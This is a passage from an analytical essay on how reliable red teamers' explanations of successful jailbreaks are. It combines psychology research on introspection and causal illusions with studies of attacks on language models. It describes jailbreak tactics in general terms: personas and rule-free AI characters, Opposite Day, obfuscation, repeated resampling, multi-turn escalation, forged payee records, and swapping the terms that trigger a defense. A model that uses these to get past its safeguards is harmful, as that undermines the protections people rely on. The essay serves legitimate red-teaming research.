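Early studies found little agreement between stated and fitted weights. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study by Slovic and colleagues in which the two correlated only 0.34 for 13 professional stockbrokers. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that there was any correlation at all, but they doubted that it came from introspection. Brokers learn in training which figures should matter, so they could state roughly the right weights before rating any stocks. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking brokers what weights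 they had learned to use, or what a typical broker would use, and checking whether their reports about themselves were any more accurate.

Some of the poor results may come from the method. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because they usually occur together in real patients. In an experiment, researchers invent patients who have one sign without the other, so that they can measure the effect of each. The doctor relies sometimes on one sign and sometimes on the other, so a model fitted to the doctor's judgments gives each only moderate importance. When asked, the doctor truthfully rates both as very important. These ratings look wrong even though the doctor understands their own habit quite well.

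People are also better at recognizing their weights than at producing them. Harries and colleagues asked doctors whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including the doctor's own, and asked them to pick the three closest to how they made decisions. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Asking sooner helps as well. Lagnado and colleagues asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue, and found that their answers correlated strongly with the fitted weights.

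The best recent evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, with nine attributes of each option in a table. The researchers fitted models of simple strategies, such as choosing by a single attribute, as well as a weighted sum of all nine attributes, and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people's self-knowledge look worse than it was.

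Stated and fitted weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of movies. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average of 0.44. About half of the participants in the homes studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole strategy correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

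Morris and colleagues then ran a much harder version of the observer test. Nisbett and Bellows had given their observers only a summary of the situation. Morris's observers each saw every choice that one participant had made and earned more money for describing that person's decision process accurately. The observers' correlations were still lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. So the participants knew something about their choices that a motivated outsider couldn't work out from the same record. That knowledge may not have come from introspection, since people also know things about their own tastes and past, but it was enough to pass Nisbett and Wilson's test.

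The conditions favored accurate explanations, because the table listed every attribute that could matter and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing (but not that they would have to report it). Accuracy varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance. Neither experience of choosing homes or movies nor participants' ratings of their own insight predicted accuracy, which is a reason to be careful about trusting explanations just because the red teamer is experienced or seems self-aware.

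A student thesis by Farber (2026) found evidence to the contrary. In it, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that, judging by their choices, mattered most to them. About 11% would have done so by picking at random. But Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring how much weight one person gives each attribute takes a large number. With only 27, Farber's estimates of the top attribute may often have been wrong, so some of the mismatches could be measurement errors. The study by Morris and colleagues deserves more weight because it was much larger and fit each person's strategy better.

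### When a red teamer's account is likely to be accurate

People explain their own choices most accurately when only a few obvious factors matter, they paid attention to those factors while choosing, and someone asks them soon afterwards. They are less accurate when the real influence is easy to overlook and a more plausible one is available. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to be most confident in their explanations when the possible causes are few, noticeable and plausible, whether or not they are the real causes.

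A red teamer's big decisions fit the conditions for accurate self-reports fairly well. Someone who decides to add a teacher to the prompt after a refusal is making a deliberate choice for a reason they can put into words. If they write that reason down immediately, there is little reason to suspect confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their own intentions and what they were attending to better than observers do.

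Smaller decisions fit less well, because a prompt has no table of attributes. Its length, word order, tone and formatting can vary, and the writer may settle many of them by feel. A red teamer may never have had a reason for putting the rules at the end instead of the beginning, and an interviewer who asks why may prompt them to supply one. The interviewer can reduce this risk by saying that "I don't know" is a useful answer.

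Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was present and fill the gaps with theories. Red teamers can draw these theories from guides and taxonomies that explain how each technique is supposed to work. A red teamer who followed such a guide can accurately report having done so, much as a broker can recite the rules learned in training. But a red teamer who improvised and wrote the annotation a week later might describe the same textbook tactic.

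A red teamer explaining why a model complied is in the position of the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues, who watched someone else's choices. Those observers still learned a good deal, and their descriptions of how people chose homes correlated about 0.63 with the fitted weights. But they had 100 choices between options that the researchers had deliberately varied, and a record of exactly what the person had seen each time. An attacker usually has far fewer replies to learn from, and has often changed several parts of the prompt between attempts.

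## Learning by trial and error from a model whose answers vary

An attacker who sees a model refuse thirty prompts and answer the thirty-first has run a rough experiment, and their explanation is the conclusion they drew from it. People can improve at a task this way, and psychologists have used simulated machines to study whether they also learn why their actions work.

### Skill that people cannot describe

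For Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, people ran a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to keep production on target. They did not know that output followed a simple equation,

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁,

where W is the number of workers in hundreds, P is the output in thousands of tons, and both stay between 1 and 12. If the factory last made 5,000 tons and someone hires 800 workers, it makes 11,000. On about two thirds of the turns the computer also moved the result up or down one step at random, so the same choice in the same situation could turn out differently.

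With practice, people got better at controlling such systems but no better at answering questions about them. In the first experiment, the better controllers tended to give worse answers. Many psychologists concluded that people can learn in a way that leaves them with little to report. Dienes and Berry (1997) write that people can learn to reach and hold a target without being able to freely describe to others how to make the decisions.

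Good controllers may give worse answers simply because they see less of the system, as Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) point out in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. Someone who has reached 9,000 tons can more or less stay there by hiring 900 workers every turn, while someone who keeps missing the target sees many combinations of output and workforce. The questionnaire sampled from all 144 combinations. In two new experiments, better controllers did meet fewer different combinations, and people who had met more of them answered more questions correctly, although the pattern held only under some conditions.

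Both explanations are reasons to doubt an attacker's account of why a jailbreak works. An attacker who finds a template that works has good reason to keep using it unchanged, since testing it without the scene or the closing instructions would use up attempts on prompts they expect to fail.

### Credit for causes that do nothing

Besides failing to report a real rule, as in the sugar factory, people sometimes report a causal link that doesn't exist. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes the standard experiment. Volunteers see a series of patients with a made-up disease, learn whether each one took a drug and whether each one recovered, then rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The experimenter makes recovery equally common with and without the drug, so the correct rating is zero. Volunteers often rate it higher, an error psychologists call a causal illusion.

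The illusion is stronger when the outcome or the supposed cause is frequent. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* recounts an experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which people pressed a button that had no effect on a green light. They were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often. *Illusions of causality*, by Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), reports that people believe more strongly in a useless cause when it is present 75% of the time than when it is present 25% of the time, particularly if the outcome is also common.

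Suppose an attacker sends 40 prompts to a weakly defended model, 30 of them with a persona, and succeeds 60% of the time either way. That gives 18 successes with a persona and 6 without. The persona made no difference, but it was present in three quarters of the successes, which are the cases the attacker is likely to remember.

People who can choose when to act tend to create this imbalance themselves. In *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment Facilitates the Development of a Belief in Its Effectiveness*, participants who heard nothing about side effects gave a useless medicine often and overrated it, while those who knew it had side effects gave it less often and did not overrate it. Adding a persona takes an attacker a few seconds of typing, so they have little reason not to do it every time.

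Incentives also affect whether people report a cause. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* reviews experiments that separate people's ability to detect a causal relationship from their readiness to report one. Frequent outcomes mainly increased readiness, as did rewarding people more for correctly reporting a cause than for correctly reporting that there was none. Annotation forms that require a tactic label likewise push red teamers toward naming a cause.

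These experiments fit some attackers better than others. The illusion should be strongest for someone who constantly uses the same few techniques against a model that often complies. It should be weaker against a well-defended model, where attacks rarely succeed, but rare successes lead to a different mistake.

### The last edit before a success

Suppose that a model complies with a request 5% of the time, however the attacker words it, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

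1 − (1 − 0.05)ᴺ,

which is 64% for 20 attempts. An attacker who edits the prompt after every refusal will therefore probably succeed within 20 drafts, even though none of the edits does anything.

An attacker who stops at the first success will always see the draft before the last edit fail and the draft after it work, unless the first draft works. This looks like good evidence that the last edit helped, but the pattern would appear whether or not it did.

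A success right after an edit is still some evidence that the edit helped. Suppose attackers try 2,000 edits, of which 100 raise the success rate from 5% to 50% and the other 1,900 do nothing. If they test each edit once, they will see about 50 successes from the useful edits and 95 from the useless ones. If they credit the edit after each success, they will be right about a third of the time. About 50 useful edits would also fail, and the attackers might discard them.

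A 5% success rate is realistic for some attacks. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) tested 5,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests, with changes such as scrambled letters and altered capitalization. A small Llama model complied with 26,946 of the 795,000 prompts, or 3.4%.

Attackers can succeed by resending the same request without editing it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model, 100 times each with identical wording. None had succeeded when sent once. With 100 tries, their stricter automated judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and a rough check by hand found at least one for 42%. A cruder test, which only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, found at least one for every request, partly because it counted incoherent answers as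 successes.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that repetition alone could nearly match an elaborate attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests to the chat version of the same model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so some of the successes were answers the model had no reason to refuse. Still, an attacker who edited the request before each of the 50 tries could easily have credited the latest edit for a success that came from repetition.

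The 5% example simplifies by giving every request the same chance of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each request its own success rate, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that these rates can fall into two groups, with some requests succeeding on nearly every try and many others only rarely. If one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but 20 tries at a randomly chosen request have only a 5% chance of success, rather than 64%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that attempts may not be independent, since near-duplicate prompts tend to succeed or fail together. The 64% figure is therefore a fair warning that repeated tries can succeed by luck, but it does not predict the outcome of any particular attack.

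### Rerunning the winning prompt

An attacker can easily check how often a winning prompt works by sending it ten more times, in fresh conversations, and counting the successes. The count must exclude the original success, because that success is why the attacker picked the prompt.

| True success rate | Chance of three or more successes in ten reruns |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 32% |
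| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 95% |

A prompt that succeeds three or more times is very unlikely to have a true success rate of 5%. In the example with 2,000 edits, about 47 of the 50 useful edits that had worked once would pass this test, along with about one of the 95 useless ones.

The test is much worse at recognizing moderate improvements. An edit that quadruples the success rate from 5% to 20% still fails the test two times out of three. An attacker who wants to detect effects of this size needs more reruns. With 30 reruns and a threshold of five successes, a prompt with a true success rate of 5% passes about 2% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% passes 90% of the time.

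Passing the test doesn't show that the last edit made the prompt work, because the previous draft may have failed once by chance. The attacker would also need to rerun that draft, but few people would think to retest a prompt they had written off. A clear difference between the two drafts would be evidence that the last edit helped, but not that a persona or scene in both drafts did.

Randomness can hide real effects as well as create false ones. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared attacks on models in different states, such as different personas. For one attack, the differences between states were largest at temperature 0 and shrank as the temperature rose, perhaps because random variation partly obscured them. Another attack showed the opposite pattern, so lowering the temperature does not always make differences easier to detect.

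### How often successful prompts succeed again

Rerunning a prompt also helps to separate luck from wording. Let p be the success rate of one particular wording. If an attacker draws wordings at random and keeps one that has worked once, the chance that it works again is

(average of p²) / (average of p).

If every wording has a 5% chance of working, a prompt that has worked once has a 5% chance of working again. If one wording in ten works half the time and the others never work, the average success rate is still 5%, but a prompt that has worked once has a 50% chance of working again. An attacker who only counts first successes can't tell these two cases apart.

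Actual results fall in between. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent random variations of harmful requests to the leading models of the time until one worked, then sent each successful prompt another 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, images 25% and audio 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet. (The paper's summaries vary, giving about 20% overall in one place and 32% for text in another.) At temperature 0, successful prompts tended either to keep working or to keep failing.

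These models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate how an attacker's report of a single success can mislead. A typical winning text prompt had a real effect, since it worked far more often than a random variation would, but it failed on most reruns. Someone who wrote down "this prompt works" after one success would usually have been wrong about the next attempt.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) measured luck and wording separately. For each harmful request, Biroli typically made 100 variations and drew 300 answers to each, which gives a separate success rate for every variation. The variations came from adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so they only roughly approximate a person's edits. The fitted values imply that, for a typical request to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random variation works about 5% of the time, and one that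 has just worked has about a 10% chance of working again. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures are about 8% and 33%. Attackers who credit their wording would be mostly wrong about the Qwen model and have a much better case with the Llama model, but they can't tell from a single success which kind of model they have.

Some successes are unreliable because of how they are scored. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if an automated judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge's randomness had caused all of it. An attacker who relies on an automated score may therefore credit an edit for a success when the answer was borderline and the judge happened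 to label it harmful.

By contrast, requests without a jailbreak give fairly consistent results. Larsen found that one reply from a small Llama model matched the majority verdict of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Jailbreaks are harder to learn from because attackers keep working on the prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

Choosing the best of many variants adds another source of error. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 settings of one attack that teaches the model a code. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, about five times the average across settings. An attacker who reports their best result as typical of the technique will greatly overstate its success rate, even if they remember that result correctly.

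### Conversations and repeated tries

Many attackers prefer to start a conversation with harmless questions and lead up to the forbidden one. They tend to credit success to the trust or context that the conversation built up. But a ten-turn conversation also gives the model ten chances to give a forbidden answer. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) suggests that if an attack counts as successful whenever any of its N turns works, it should at least succeed more often than sending N separate prompts. If it doesn't, simple repeated attempts would have worked at least as well.

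*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much five automated conversational attacks depend on extra tries. Each attack first had up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then only 10, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Three attacks became much less successful under the tighter limits. Against GPT-5, their success rates fell from 81% to 46%, from 57% to 32% and from 35% to 15%. The other two hardly changed. One of these, which escalates gradually and adapts each message to the model's last reply, succeeded 24% of the time with the larger budget and 25% with the smaller one.

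So repeated tries explain a good part of the success of some conversational attacks and almost none of the success of others. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method of writing the messages made the largest difference once the budgets were equal, so the content of the conversation matters. But running one fixed strategy several times, with some randomness in the messages, eventually did about as well as running a different planned strategy each time. An attacker who tries eight strategies and succeeds with the eighth could easily have succeeded by running the first one eight times.

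Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), automated attackers learned to manipulate an AI agent with either a single message or up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the two approaches reached similar peak success rates during training, 73% and 77%. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations beat single adversarial prompts, and that the gap grew with the number of turns. This fits the idea that context builds up, but the single prompt always got only one try, so the extra chances in longer conversations could also explain some of the growing gap.

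Attacks written by people show that the earlier conversation can matter a great deal in some cases. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed attacks on 14 models from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI banking agent pay someone it shouldn't. Each model received either the attacker's last message alone or the whole conversation. This made little difference for most kinds of attack. The exception was attacks that used a forged record showing that the bank had already checked the payee. These succeeded in 1 of 532 runs with the last message alone and in 111 of 1,441 runs with the whole conversation.

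If every message succeeded as often as the last one, a conversation would need about 40 messages to produce that increase. The lower rate rests on a single success, so the comparison is shaky, but extra chances probably don't explain the whole gap. An attacker who said the forged record worked because of the earlier messages would probably have been right. That explanation would have had little support for an ordinary appeal to authority, where the last message alone succeeded in 5 of 18,885 runs and the full conversation in 13 of 17,666.

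### When experience teaches something true

Attackers can learn by trial and error what makes a jailbreak work, most easily when the model responds consistently. Suppose a prompt works 90% of the time, but fails three times in a row after the attacker removes the scene. If the scene made no difference, this would happen once in a thousand times, so three tries are enough to show that removing it matters. If the original prompt worked only 30% of the time, three failures in a row would happen about a third of the time even if the scene made no difference.

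Skilled attackers can put themselves in this position by keeping only prompts that work repeatedly. Monteuuis and colleagues tried requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, before accepting a prompt, and success under their later ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. An attacker who discards one-off successes in the same way keeps fewer prompts but can learn much more from changing them.

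Buchner and colleagues also expect that people with enough practice at running the sugar factory will eventually work out a rule much like the equation, and will then both control the factory well and answer questions about it correctly. In *Interactive tasks and the implicit-explicit distinction*, Berry and Broadbent later found that it matters a great deal how obvious the link is between a decision and its result. An attacker can see the link fairly easily if they change one thing and the model switches from refusing every time to complying every time, but much less easily if they rewrite half the prompt and the model complies slightly more often.

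Hundreds of attempts across many requests average out much of the luck, if the attacker also remembers the failures and sometimes leaves out their favorite technique. This gives some reason to trust an experienced attacker's general sense of what works, like that of the expert who chose techniques well for Timm and colleagues. The attacker's explanation of a particular success may still rest on a single reply.

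What an attacker learns can be accurate and still depend on how many times they try. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one using random changes to the text and the other using prompts written by a trained model. The random changes did worse on a single try but better by 15 tries. An attacker who gives up after one refusal could therefore conclude that the trained model's prompts work better, while one who keeps resending could conclude the opposite.

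They also depend on the model. In the banking contest, 73 of 2,809 replayed conversations got a forbidden payment out of at least one of the 14 models, and 33 of those worked on exactly one. No attack worked on more than five. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between the models, but the comparison ran each conversation only once per model, so an attack that failed on a model might have worked on the next try.

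## What red teamers say and write about their attacks

Red teamers have described their attacks in long interviews, surveys and short notes filed with each prompt. Some offer detailed theories about how a language model handles text and others insist that nobody knows why any attack works, but few of them had a way to check.

### Theories, metaphors and alchemy

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT made such attacks easy for anyone to try. They started with the people who posted most about jailbreaks online and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm.

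The interviews produced 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour per person. After the first one, the researchers decided that concrete examples would help, so they began asking people to share their screens and carry out an attack live, which they call a think-aloud method. They also encouraged people to reflect on their approach and motives, so the recordings probably mix passing thoughts with after-the-fact explanations, which Ericsson and Simon wanted to keep separate.

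The researchers used these interviews to build a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Most of the technique names are the interviewees' own words, but the researchers named the strategies themselves. They invited one early interviewee to help analyze the other interviews, so the list is not entirely an outsider's view of the community. Because they wanted to map the range of practices, they mostly avoided counting how many people held a view. The study is good evidence that some skilled attackers held a given theory, but not of how common that theory was.

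Several interviewees said they distracted the model. One used an unrelated task to "slip something through the filter". Another thought that a model attaches itself to a context, so an attacker who suddenly changes the context also changes the model's priorities and ends up "bypassing its net". These two explanations lead to different predictions. If a filter screens requests for forbidden content, the attacker has to disguise the request, and changing the subject alone should do little. But an undisguised request might get through if the context changes the model's priorities. An attacker who disguises the request and changes the subject in the same prompt can't tell which explanation is right.

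Other explanations concerned the text that models learn from. One interviewee wrote prompts as a professor would write to a student, with correct spelling and capitalization, because people speculate that on the internet "bad questions tend to elicit bad answers". This theory is sensible, but the interviewee was talking about getting a more correct answer to a programming question, and it does not explain why a model would answer a question it was trained to refuse. Another interviewee described a security check written as a named person who reviewed each prompt. An attacker got past it by continuing the story so that this person died. The interviewee said this worked because the check was only a narrative to the model, which continued it as if writing a book. That explanation fits how language models work, but it would fit most other successful attacks just as well.

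Interviewees also explained models through metaphors, most often as a fortress with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often as an object they could push into a corner. Inie and colleagues point out that metaphors can influence people's reasoning without their noticing. Someone who pictures a guarded wall will tend to describe a success as getting past the guard, even if the model would have answered the same request on a second try.

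One interviewee rejected theories. He enjoyed calling prompts spells and models demons, and said this helped to "keep yourself honest" because "you're just messing around with things you don't understand". He disliked the word "toolbox", since people know what their tools do, and preferred to compare techniques to powders and potions with unknown contents. One success can show little about its cause, so his may be the most accurate explanation in the study. He still recommended methods, such as setting a scene before telling the model what to do. Another attacker, who had told a model that he was trying to do the right thing, was similarly unconcerned about why it worked: "Maybe it's reverse psychology. Anyway, it seems to have worked."

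Some interviewees knew that luck played a part. The list of techniques includes regenerating the response, starting a new conversation and changing the temperature. One person's method was to reissue the prompt or try every synonym they could think of. Reissuing the prompt would have been a good way to check whether the synonyms had any effect, but combining the two into one method only increases the number of attempts.

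A few people came closer to running experiments. One wrote his own system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message) and included an answer and a rule against revealing it. He could then see for certain whether a jailbreak had overridden the rule. Inie and colleagues say that changing the system prompt this way helps attackers judge how much weight a model gives to different instructions. Another interviewee described a grid with kinds of attack along one side and attributes such as race or age along the other, so that testers could try every combination.

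Most interviewees kept no organized record of their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should. One relied on memory and "a jumbled mess" of notes. A typical attack took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon, long enough to forget what they had tried. Without a record, neither the interviewer nor the attacker can check a remembered explanation against what happened.

### What experts copy

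Attackers can also pick up explanations from one another along with prompts. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to write a believable fake news story. Half were "experts", who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 6 or more out of 10, and half were "novices". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Participants had unlimited attempts, and the researchers saved them all, including the failures.

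Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. This never worked. The experts got more detailed answers overall, and 41 of them imitated jailbreaks that were already circulating, often reusing the same excuses and the same names for imaginary AI systems without rules. The novices' prompts were more varied. Some used a pattern the researchers had not seen before, in which the user claims to need the fake story to keep someone safe. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer, although having unlimited attempts made that easier.

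This copying can make it misleading to count how many people give an explanation. If 41 experts say that an imaginary AI without rules gets past a model's training, they may all be repeating what they read alongside the same few prompts. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than 41 separate discoveries. Some participants with access to ChatGPT asked it to suggest excuses or imaginary scenarios. If an interviewer asked one of them why they chose a particular excuse, the true answer would be that ChatGPT suggested it.

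Yu and colleagues tested which parts of one well-known kind of prompt mattered, though they did not ask participants to explain each success. They collected 448 jailbreaks from websites and forums and picked the one with the best results across three models. In this prompt, a famous historical figure questions an invented AI character. The prompt says repeatedly that the character has no morals, tells it never to refuse, and asks for detailed answers. The researchers changed these parts one at a time and sent the altered prompts with requests for misinformation.

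Giving the AI character an ordinary name made little difference. Renaming the historical figure weakened the attack slightly more, which the researchers suggest may be because his name is associated with indifference to morality. Removing all the statements about the character's lack of morals cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing the instructions never to refuse. Shortening these passages weakened the attack less than removing them. Removing the request for detail made the most harmful answers less detailed but had less effect on how often the model refused.

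So the experts in the user study were often copying names, and in this prompt the name of the AI character hardly mattered. They may never have thought it mattered, since someone who copies a prompt usually copies the name with it. Still, people remember the name and call the technique by it, even though much of this prompt's effect came from its repetitive instructions.

The result also shows that a red teamer who credits two attacks to a "persona" could be naming a major contributor to one and a modest contributor to the other. The persona added fairly little to the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues broke into parts, but its description accounted for nearly half of the success rate of the prompt that Yu and colleagues tested. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models, requests and scoring all differed.

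This ablation covers a single prompt, and its success rate counts every reply that wasn't an outright refusal, including useless ones. The researchers deleted some passages without replacing them, so those versions were shorter. The prompt came from the internet, not from a participant, and nobody asked its writer why it worked. The study therefore includes attackers' explanations and a causal test, but not for the same attack.

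The closest it comes is testing two ideas that participants suggested in a survey afterwards. One person proposed asking the model to choose between the forbidden request and a much worse one, so that it would pick the lesser of two evils. The model refused both, and the researchers suspected that the worse request had made a refusal more likely. The idea might work in a negotiation with a person, and no one could have told from the participant's reasoning that it would fail on GPT-3.5. Another participant suggested moving gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one. This failed halfway, when the requests became more harmful. The researchers describe their tests as limited, and other red teamers report success with gradual approaches, so this failure is weak evidence against the strategy in general.

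Seven participants believed that more complex prompts work better, and some asked ChatGPT to make theirs longer and more complicated. Longer prompts from the internet did succeed more often, but the correlation was only about 0.21, which means length accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in success. Longer prompts also contain more scenes, rules and repeated instructions, any of which could be responsible, so the trend doesn't show whether adding words to a particular prompt will help.

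### One label for a whole conversation

Written annotations avoid some of the problems with interviews because red teamers write them around the time of the attack and attach them to the prompts they used. A good example is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, by Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2024). They had experienced red teamers attack a small Llama 3 model with each of four added defenses. For each of 240 harmful requests, a red teamer had up to 30 minutes to get an answer through conversation. The red teamers succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defense.

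The researchers published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. Red teamers gave each one a tactic label and wrote a message about their design choices and other ideas they had tried. The dataset also records how long the attack took and the temperature setting. The label had to be one of seven:

- a direct request
- echoing, in which the model repeats or expands on a harmful statement
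- hidden intention, a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request
- injection, which supplies specific input to get a particular result
- obfuscation
- output format
- request framing, which includes fiction, urgency and emotional appeals

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak can combine several tactics, but red teamers had to choose the dominant one. Some examples in the paper include tactics that their labels leave out. In a conversation labeled as obfuscation, the red teamer first asks the model to read a passage without commenting, then uses unusual characters to disguise a request to edit it, and then asks for the whole text without any disclaimers. The full taxonomy lists the removal of disclaimers under output format. In another example of obfuscation, the red teamer also tells the model that it is Opposite Day, which belongs under request framing. In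 the example of echoing, the user first claims to be a political science professor, and the taxonomy also has an entry for appeals to authority.

Sometimes an attack has no dominant tactic. For example, an attack might work only if it both disguises a word and builds up gradually, in which case both tactics cause its success. A red teamer filling in the form still has to pick one, and will probably pick the tactic that took the most thought or has the most familiar name.

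The labels also don't include persistence. Inie and colleagues counted regenerating a response as a technique because their interviewees talked about it. Li's red teamers could switch between three temperatures, and some of their comments suggest they could also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue from there. Someone who got an answer on the fourth try at the same message would have to credit one of the seven tactics. The published conversation might not show the three failures, if it includes only the final branch.

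Because the dataset contains only successes, the number of times a label appears is hard to interpret. For any tactic,

share of successes = share of attempts × (success rate with the tactic ÷ overall success rate).

Counts of successful attacks can't show which tactic works best, because they leave out how often red teamers tried each one. Suppose obfuscation accounts for 30% of the successes. It was as effective as the average attack if red teamers used it in 30% of their attempts, half as effective if they used it in 60%, and twice as effective if they used it in 15%. Li and colleagues note that obfuscation, hidden intention and direct requests appear among the successes against every defense, and suggest that the defenses share these vulnerabilities. That is reasonable if it means only that each tactic sometimes works against each defense.

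Many failures are missing. The reported success rates imply that red teamers had no confirmed success on about 275 of the 960 combinations of request and defense. They presumably used many of the same tactics on those requests. The messages may mention some failed ideas, but a reader can't tell how many went unmentioned.

### What the red teamers disagreed about

Li and colleagues also gave the red teamers an optional survey on each defense's strengths and weaknesses and which tactics worked better than others against it. They published the answers without names or counts, but it is still rare to see several people explain their results against the same system.

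Red teamers often disagreed about what worked against a given defense. Against one called LAT, one red teamer found that the model resisted fiction more than other models did, while another reported a lot of success with it. A third called LAT nearly invulnerable to Opposite Day. But the person who succeeded with fiction did so by telling the model that it was on "Bizarro Earth", where everything is reversed, and the taxonomy treats mirror worlds like this as the same technique as Opposite Day. Against a defense called DERTA, one person said that fiction worked pretty well in general, and another said that it was far less effective than usual.

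Each of them may have described their own attempts accurately, since they attacked different requests, worded their fictions differently and had different luck. The disagreement casts more doubt on general claims such as "this model is immune to Opposite Day", which people based on a small and uneven set of attempts. Someone who read only one of these comments couldn't tell that a colleague had found the opposite.

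Some of the red teamers noticed the problem. One relied heavily on Opposite Day against DERTA but didn't know whether the model was especially vulnerable to it or whether everything else worked badly. "I use that trick anywhere I can," they wrote. Another thought that repeating requests worked on DERTA but wasn't sure they had been as persistent with other models.

A third red teamer suspected that LAT could still recall prompts they had deleted from the conversation, so they sent harmless messages between attempts, on topics such as sheep in New Zealand. They admitted, "I don't know if it made a difference." They could easily have tested this by sending the messages before a randomly chosen half of their attempts and comparing the results. But the messages took almost no effort to send, and their job was to break the model within 30 minutes, so they had little reason to run the test.

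The red teamers agreed much more about a defense called RR, which made the model produce gibberish when it reached certain terms. Several said replacing those terms with other words or invented ones worked well. One asked the model to define one term at a time, wrote down which terms set off the gibberish, and started again with new words for those concepts.

This is much better evidence than most of the other comments. The red teamer changed one term at a time while keeping the question the same, and the result was obvious. If particular terms set off the defense, the same question without them should get a normal answer, and the red teamer could check that within seconds. The test supports this specific claim about the prompt, though it doesn't show that the new words were enough for the whole attack to succeed, since red teamers also chose how to frame the request and when to make it.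 It also suggests that attackers explain a defense best when it fails visibly and in the same way each time.

Other comments described what the model believed. One red teamer used another language model to write fake scholarly articles and fed them to a defense called CYGNET, saying that this could trick the model into treating harmful ideas as harmless. The attack may well have worked, but several features of a long academic document could explain why. The document might have made the request seem less harmful, as the red teamer thought, or it might have set a style that the model continued in its reply. A reply in the same academic style would fit either explanation.

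### Plans written before the attack

An older dataset has some strengths that Li's lacks. For Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 324 crowdworkers carried out 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models. Before each attack, the worker wrote a short description of how they intended to do it. Afterwards, they rated its success from 0 to 4. These are the only two fields in which attackers described or judged their own work. According to Anthropic's guide to the data, the short tags that describe some of the attacks came from other crowdworkers, who read the conversations later. (The guide says that the descriptions explain how workers "tried" to attack the model, which sounds as if they wrote them afterwards, but the paper is clear that they came first.)

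| | Li and colleagues | Ganguli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
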